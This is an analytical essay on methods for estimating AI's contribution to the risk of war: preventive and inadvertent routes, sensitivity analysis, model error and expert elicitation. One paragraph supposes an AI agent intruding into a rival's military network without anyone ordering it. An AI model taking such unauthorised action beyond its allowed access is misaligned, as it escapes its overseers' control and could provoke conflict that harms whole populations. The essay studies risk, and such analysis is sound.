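Suppose, purely for illustration, that the yearly rate is 0.9% for wars unrelated to AI, 0.4% for preventive wars over AI and 0.2% for inadvertent wars caused by AI. These rates add up to 1.5% a year, which gives a 13.9% chance of war over ten years.

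| Route | Yearly rate | Chance that it causes the first war within ten years | Fall in the total if this route alone disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes unrelated to AI | 0.9% | 8.4% | 8.1 points |
| Preventive war | 0.4% | 3.7% | 3.5 points |
| Inadvertent war | 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.7 points |

The middle column adds up to 14.0% instead of 13.9% only because of rounding.

The preventive route accounts for 3.7 points of the total, but removing it lowers the total by only 3.5, because a country that avoids a preventive war can still have another war later in the decade. On average, about five years remain after the preventive war would have begun. The other causes have a combined rate of 1.1% a year, so the chance that they start a war in that time is roughly 5%. Five per cent of 3.7 points is about 0.2 points, which is the difference between the two figures.

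Removing both AI routes leaves the 0.9% rate and an 8.6% chance of war. AI's marginal contribution is therefore 5.3 percentage points, slightly less than the 5.6 points in the middle column. The overall risk multiplier is 1.5/0.9, or 1.67.

That multiplier is correct only if the 0.2% excludes accidents that would have caused wars without AI. If ordinary radar faults accounted for half of the 0.2%, the rate without AI would be 1.0% and the multiplier would be 1.5. An analyst who uses the accident model should therefore enter only the increase that AI causes, not the whole rate of inadvertent war.

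### When fear and accidents interact

Adding the risks of deliberate and inadvertent war is too simple if fear of AGI affects accidents, and fear can make a false warning more dangerous, as a crisis does. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* compares this to a forest, where most sparks go out and background conditions often determine which ones spread. According to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, every great-power government before 1914 feared that a major European war was inevitable in the near future, and this fatalism influenced most of their decisions.

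Suppose leaders fear a rival's AGI in half of all futures. The preventive rate is 0.8% in those futures and zero in the others, so the average is still 0.4%. The analyst has estimated an inadvertent rate of 0.2% from calm conditions, but fear triples it to 0.6%. The total yearly rate is then 2.3% in fearful futures and 1.1% in calm ones. Over ten years, the chances of war are 20.5% and 10.4%, which average 15.5%. Simple addition gave 13.9% because it applied the calm inadvertent rate in every future.

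Double counting causes the opposite error. In fearful futures, 0.4 percentage points of the 0.6% inadvertent rate come from wars that require both an accident and fear of AGI. If one team counts these wars as accidents and another counts them as products of fear, the total rate of war in those futures rises to 2.7%, and the average chance of war over ten years rises to 17.0%. To avoid this, the analyst can give mixed wars their own rate and exclude them from the deliberate and inadvertent rates.

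Mixed wars also make the effects of different remedies overlap. In this example, removing the fear would lower the ten-year risk by 5.1 percentage points, and removing AI accidents would lower it by 3.4. Doing both would lower it by 6.9 points rather than 8.5, because either remedy alone prevents the mixed wars.

Accidents can also create fear. A government that finds a rival's AI agent in its military network may see the intrusion as proof of hostile plans, even if nobody ordered it. Suppose incidents turn calm futures into fearful ones at a rate of 10% a year. In futures that start calm, the chance of war within ten years then rises from 10.4% to 14.2%, and the overall chance rises from 15.5% to 17.4%. This increase is a real effect of AI, unlike the one from double counting.

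The interaction could also lower the risk. CNAS notes that leaders often show restraint when the stakes are high, so fear might make them check a warning more carefully. If it did, using the accident rate from calm periods would overstate the total risk. The example's threefold increase is a guess, and an increase is more plausible for commanders with minutes to decide than for leaders with days.

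### Policies that help one route and hurt the other

Letting rivals see into AI projects could avert a preventive war based on a false alarm. IAPS suggests that people who favour a standoff based on sabotage should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would let rivals learn more about each other's projects, and effective cyberattacks would make missile strikes less likely. But weaker security would leave data centres open to more intruders. Defenders who found foreign code might not know whether a spy or a saboteur had put it there, so they could misread such intrusions more often. Mueller adds that openness may reduce suspicion while making it easier for a rival to attack.

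Hardened data centres can discourage a preventive attack, but their effect on inadvertent war depends partly on where they are. HCSS's scenarios for unintentional escalation include attacks on command and intelligence systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A data centre inside a protected military complex could create a similar danger, because an intruder looking for an AI model might seem to be attacking nuclear command. IAPS mentions that placing data centres at remote sites, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, could limit deaths and escalation if sabotage occurs. Those sites would also make sabotage less risky for the attacker, and so perhaps more tempting.

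Faster automated defences might stop an attack that people would notice too late, which would make a preventive strike less attractive. They might also respond to a false alarm before anyone could check it. If the defences cut the preventive rate from 0.4% to 0.3% but doubled the inadvertent rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, the ten-year risk would rise from 13.9% to 14.8%. A government that measured only deterrence would wrongly conclude that the defences had made war less likely.

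Conventional military spending involves a similar trade-off. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, which formally models conventional forces and nuclear escalation, finds that a state may need to spend either more or less on conventional forces for deterrence when inadvertent nuclear escalation is possible.

Better tools for tracing attacks could reduce the risk of war by both routes, by discouraging covert sabotage and by clearing innocent countries after an accident. Mueller considers such tools unequivocally desirable.

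## Which input carries the most uncertainty in each method

An analyst with time for one more study should examine the input that adds the most uncertainty to the answer. When a method multiplies its inputs, a short calculation can identify that input.

### A logarithmic calculation for products

If Y = *a* × *b*, then ln Y = ln *a* + ln *b*. If the errors in *a* and *b* are independent, the variance of ln Y is the sum of the variances of ln *a* and ln *b*.

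1. Give each input a plausible range.
2. Divide the top of the range by the bottom and take the natural logarithm of the ratio.
3. Square it, because variances add up and ranges do not.
4. Divide each square by the sum of the squares. The result is that input's share of the uncertainty.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) measured uncertainty in a similar way for the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. It put the uncertainty about how fast stars form at less than one power of ten, and about how often life begins at 200 or more. Even with every other factor fixed at its most optimistic published value, uncertainty about how often life begins left a 41% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

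The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, since a shared cause can widen the total uncertainty and obscure how much each input contributes. The ranges must also be comparable, so a 99% range for one input should not be paired with a 50% range for another. The probabilities should be small, because a logarithmic scale has no upper limit but a probability cannot exceed 1.

### The multiplier and the chain

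Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline hazard is between 0.5% and 1.5% a year and the risk multiplier is between 0.7 and 4. The high-to-low ratios are 3 for the baseline and 5.7 for the multiplier, and their squared logarithms are 1.21 and 3.04. The multiplier therefore carries about 72% of the uncertainty and the baseline 28%.

These are shares of the uncertainty about the total rate of war. AI's marginal contribution can be negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the analyst has to vary one input at a time instead. With the multiplier held at 1.67, the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, moving the baseline across its range raises AI's ten-year contribution from 3.2 to 8.3 percentage points. With the baseline held at its middle value of 0.87%, moving the multiplier across its range raises the contribution from −2.4 to +21 points. More research on the historical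 frequency of war would do little to narrow this second range.

The next table applies the calculation to the sabotage chain, again with illustrative ranges. Delaney's central values all lie inside them.

| Step, given an American bid for ASI | Range | Top ÷ bottom | Squared logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | 0.4–0.9 | 2.25 | 0.66 | 7% |
| China attacks effectively | 0.2–0.9 | 4.5 | 2.26 | 24% |
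| The United States refuses to back down | 0.1–0.7 | 7 | 3.79 | 41% |
| Refusal leads to war | 0.1–0.5 | 5 | 2.59 | 28% |

The last two steps carry more than two-thirds of the uncertainty, and they are the least studied. Critics and defenders of the sabotage strategy have written at length about whether ASI could disempower China, but Delaney gives no probability for the step from refusal to war. The statistician Jane Booker calls this habit "pearl polishing" in a chapter of *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021). Analysts work on the parts of a problem with the most data because they are easier to analyse. Her example is the Cold War, when American analysts concentrated on calculating nuclear exchanges and neglected culture, psychology and politics.

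Multiplying all the low values in the table gives a 0.08% chance of war, and multiplying all the high values gives 28%. That range exaggerates the uncertainty, because four independent guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If we instead take the logarithm of each input's high-to-low ratio, add the squares, take the square root and convert back, the top of the range is about 21 times the bottom, or roughly 0.3% to 7%. Knowing the exact value for the first step would only reduce that ratio to 19, while knowing it for American refusal would reduce the ratio to about 10.

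The probability to report is the average, which high values pull above 1.5%, the middle of that range. The average is about 2.3% if each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the ranges cover 90% of it. If every value within each range is equally likely, the average is 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 4.3%. The analyst's choice of distribution can therefore nearly double the estimate even when the ranges stay the same.

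The shares also depend on how wide the analyst makes each range. If Delaney's three figures are right to within ten percentage points and only the step from refusal to war keeps its range of 0.1 to 0.5, that step accounts for 85% of the uncertainty.

Each input's share of the uncertainty also depends on the outcome being forecast. A 0.1 to 0.7 chance that the United States refuses a slowdown is the same as a 0.3 to 0.9 chance that it accepts one, but the first range spans a factor of seven and the second a factor of three. In a chain that ends with the United States accepting a slowdown, its decision carries only 29% of the uncertainty, and whether China attacks effectively carries 55%. A study that is useful for forecasting a slowdown may therefore be of little use for forecasting war.

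### The other methods

In the accident model, most of the uncertainty is in the last step, from incident to war. The recorded number of missile display conferences per year varies sixfold. Barrett and colleagues have only one case for estimating the chance that leaders would launch in response to a convincing false alarm in calm times. Their method gives a 90% range of about 2.5% to 78%, a factor of 30. If these were the only inputs, the launch decision would account for nearly 80% of the uncertainty. The true share is probably higher, because the sixfold range reflects differences between years more than doubt about the average.

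Evidence about that last step may come from how states build their forces. Horowitz (2026) tentatively suggests that the more confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that raise the risk of machine-speed escalation.

The bargaining model's answer flips when an input crosses a threshold, rather than changing in proportion to each input as a product would. PyApprox's tutorial *Sensitivity Analysis* distinguishes an input's direct effect from its total effect, which includes its interactions with other inputs. The distinction matters here because the model predicts an attack only if the shift in power is large and the losses from war are small enough.

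Take a 30% chance that the declining state's leaders expect a large shift and a 20% chance that they think war would cost less than the threshold, as in the earlier example without its middle case. Learning the first fact would remove on average 15% of the uncertainty about whether they attack, and learning the second would remove 26%. The other 60% disappears only when the analyst knows both. The perceived shift and the perceived cost of war therefore dominate together, and a study of either alone would be disappointing. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

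In models of belief, the most uncertain input is how leaders update their beliefs on new evidence. In an invented example, leaders see a 20% chance that a rival is about to pull ahead decisively, and they would attack if they thought it 39% likely. A spy then reports a breakthrough. If they consider such a report twice as likely when the rival really is about to pull ahead as when it isn't, their estimate rises to 33% and they hold back. If they consider it three times as likely, their estimate rises to 43% and they attack. Outside analysts can't tell which of the two ratios the leaders would use. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an AI Frontiers essay, points to the related difficulty that governments have to judge rival projects they can't see clearly.

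In models based on arrival dates, the hazard rate after AGI usually contributes the most uncertainty, but this depends on the horizon. In the earlier example, where AGI arrives at the end of 2028, raising the later hazard rate from 0.225% to 1.8% raises the ten-year chance of war from 8.6% to 19.4%. Raising the peak rate before arrival from 1.8% to 7.2% has almost as large an effect, increasing the chance from 10.2% to 19.4%. Over 20 years, the later rate changes the result by 22 percentage points and the peak rate by only eight, because the peak rate applies for two years and the later rate for the other 18.

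The hazard rate after AGI also has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI's paper on international security describes the first years of the Cold War as the closest historical analogue to AI's effect on geopolitics. Building a new security order then took decades of work, and the period included "harrowing close calls" and a good deal of luck. A single analogue in which luck mattered so much isn't enough to estimate whether the rate would be a quarter of normal or double.

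| Method | Inputs | Output | Dominant uncertainty | Observation that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and multiplier | Hazard rate without AI; risk multiplier | Total risk with and without AI | The multiplier | Paired forecasts of war with and without a specified part of AI |
| Chained steps | Conditional probability of each step | Risk from one route | Whether the target refuses to back down, and whether refusal leads to war | How governments have responded to sabotage that they traced to a rival |
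| Bargaining | Expected shift in power; odds of victory; cost of war | Condition for attack, then a probability | Perceived shift and perceived cost, together | Internal assessments of both by the same government |
| Leaders' beliefs | Evidence; credence; threshold for attack | Probability that leaders act | How evidence changes belief | How official assessments change after a known AI advance |
| AGI arrival dates | Weights on dates; hazard rates before and after arrival | Total risk over a horizon | Hazard rate after AGI | Whether rivals can verify limits on AI after smaller breakthroughs |
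| Accidents | Incident rate; chances that an incident goes uncaught, looks hostile and leads to war | Rate of inadvertent war | The step from incident to war | How rival governments respond to real AI incidents |

Most of the observations in the last column are about how governments behave rather than what AI systems can do. Better benchmarks would help estimate when AI capabilities will arrive, but those dates are seldom the most uncertain input.

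### Errors that no range includes

A sensitivity analysis takes the model as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the war and A for a sound argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

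Correcting for the chance that a model is wrong matters most when its estimate is very low, so a very low estimate from a single model deserves more suspicion than a moderate one. Suppose an accident model estimates the rate of war at 0.01% a year, but there is a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong and the rate is 0.5%. The corrected rate is 0.108%, nearly 11 times the original. If another model estimates 1.5% and the rate would be 2% if that model were wrong, the same 20% chance of error raises the estimate only to 1.6%.

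Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. In the bargaining method, the theory is that states weigh war against a negotiated settlement, and the model adds that they bargain once a year. An analyst makes a calculation error by, for example, using a formula beyond the point where it applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model a 60% chance given the theory, and the calculation a 95% chance of being correct. The argument then has about a 51% chance of being sound. Calculation errors are common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

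An analyst can test some structural assumptions by running the model with and without them, as Barrett and colleagues did for the assumption that mistaken launches can happen in calm times. But they treated Russia's warning system as equivalent to the American one in every run, despite some known differences, so their 350-fold interval does not include the effect of those differences.

Missing routes are a more serious gap, because a model implicitly gives any route nobody has thought of a probability of zero, with no uncertainty range. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a reliable analysis must describe, at least in principle, every way the present could lead to the outcome. No model of AI and war comes close to meeting this requirement. The report's 2023 predecessor, which has the same title, notes that fault trees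 can underestimate the chance of failure when people cannot recall or imagine important pathways.

Listing more routes can also push an estimate too high. The National Academies describe a study in which people judged the chance that a death in the United States had an unnatural cause. Their separate estimates for accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes added up to about 70% more than their estimates for the whole category. Dividing a scenario into successive steps tends to lower the estimate instead, so two analysts could reach very different totals just by dividing the problem differently.

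The choice of comparison world is not part of the calculation. More evidence would not settle it, because changing the comparison world changes the question. The analyst should therefore report a separate result for each comparison world that matters.

### Asking experts for the inputs

Most of the dominant inputs have no data, so analysts have to rely on experts, who tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In one experiment cited by the National Academies, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. The true value fell outside those ranges 41% of the time, and 23% of the time after a round of feedback. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges given before feedback needed to be nearly three times as wide. If people were equally overconfident about every input, each input's share of the uncertainty would stay the same, but they may well be most overconfident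 where they have had the least feedback. In that case, the last links of the chain account for even more of the uncertainty than the table shows.

Sandberg and colleagues also used the spread of published estimates as a rough measure of uncertainty. They repeatedly drew a value for each factor at random from the literature and multiplied the draws. This could work for war baselines, since a few have been published, but not for the chance that a refusal leads to war, which has no published estimates.

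Organisers of a structured elicitation try to improve experts' answers by defining each quantity exactly, choosing people with different views, training them to give probabilities and asking them to explain their reasoning. In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will. Experts whose ranges are both accurate and informative get more weight. According to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), those who fall below a chosen threshold get no weight.

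The evidence favours such weighting, but less strongly than it appears to. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, and its score came from Cooke's own formula. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites some evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse.

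On AI and war, nobody knows which seed questions would identify a good judge. Organisers could ask about the next year's AI benchmarks or military incidents, but someone who predicts those well may know little about how a president would respond to sabotage. Equal weights are therefore the safer default, and Booker recommends them unless there is a definite reason to favour some experts. The range of individual answers should appear alongside the average.

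### Whether to average the methods

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and finds that simple averages of forecasts are hard to beat, even with sophisticated weights. One reason is that estimating the weights adds error. In a recent large forecasting competition, a simple average came third for yearly data.

Averaging forecasts helps most when they err in different directions. Wang and colleagues warn that combining forecasts is unlikely to improve accuracy if they all rely on much the same information. Averaging five equally uncertain estimates with independent errors removes 80% of the error variance, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.7, it removes only 24%. The methods for estimating AI's effect on war share many inputs, including Fearon's theory, the Cold War record and often the same forecasts of AGI. An analyst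 who applies all of them also relies on the same hunches each time, so five similar answers may provide little more evidence than one.

Averaging also misleads when the methods estimate different quantities. Booker's rule is to combine only quantities with a common definition. The bargaining and accident models each estimate one route to war, so their results should be added. A model of beliefs supplies an input to the bargaining model and should not count as a further estimate. An analyst can average results only when the methods estimate the same total, for the same kind of war, period and comparison world.

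For example, the earlier illustration gave a 3.7% chance that a preventive war over AI comes first within ten years and a 1.9% chance that an inadvertent one does, which together made AI's marginal contribution 5.3 percentage points. If a separate judgement puts the multiplier at 2 on the same 0.9% baseline, the contribution is 7.9 points. Averaging the two totals gives 6.6 points. Averaging 3.7, 1.9 and 7.9 instead would give 4.5, which is lower than either total because the first two numbers each cover only one kind of war.

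Even a proper average can hide an important difference between models. If one model implies that AI adds one point and another implies 19, and both seem equally credible, ten points is the right figure for a bet. But neither model supports ten, and a government that sees only the average will not learn why the models differ. The reason might be something it could investigate, such as whether nuclear forces would survive a first strike.
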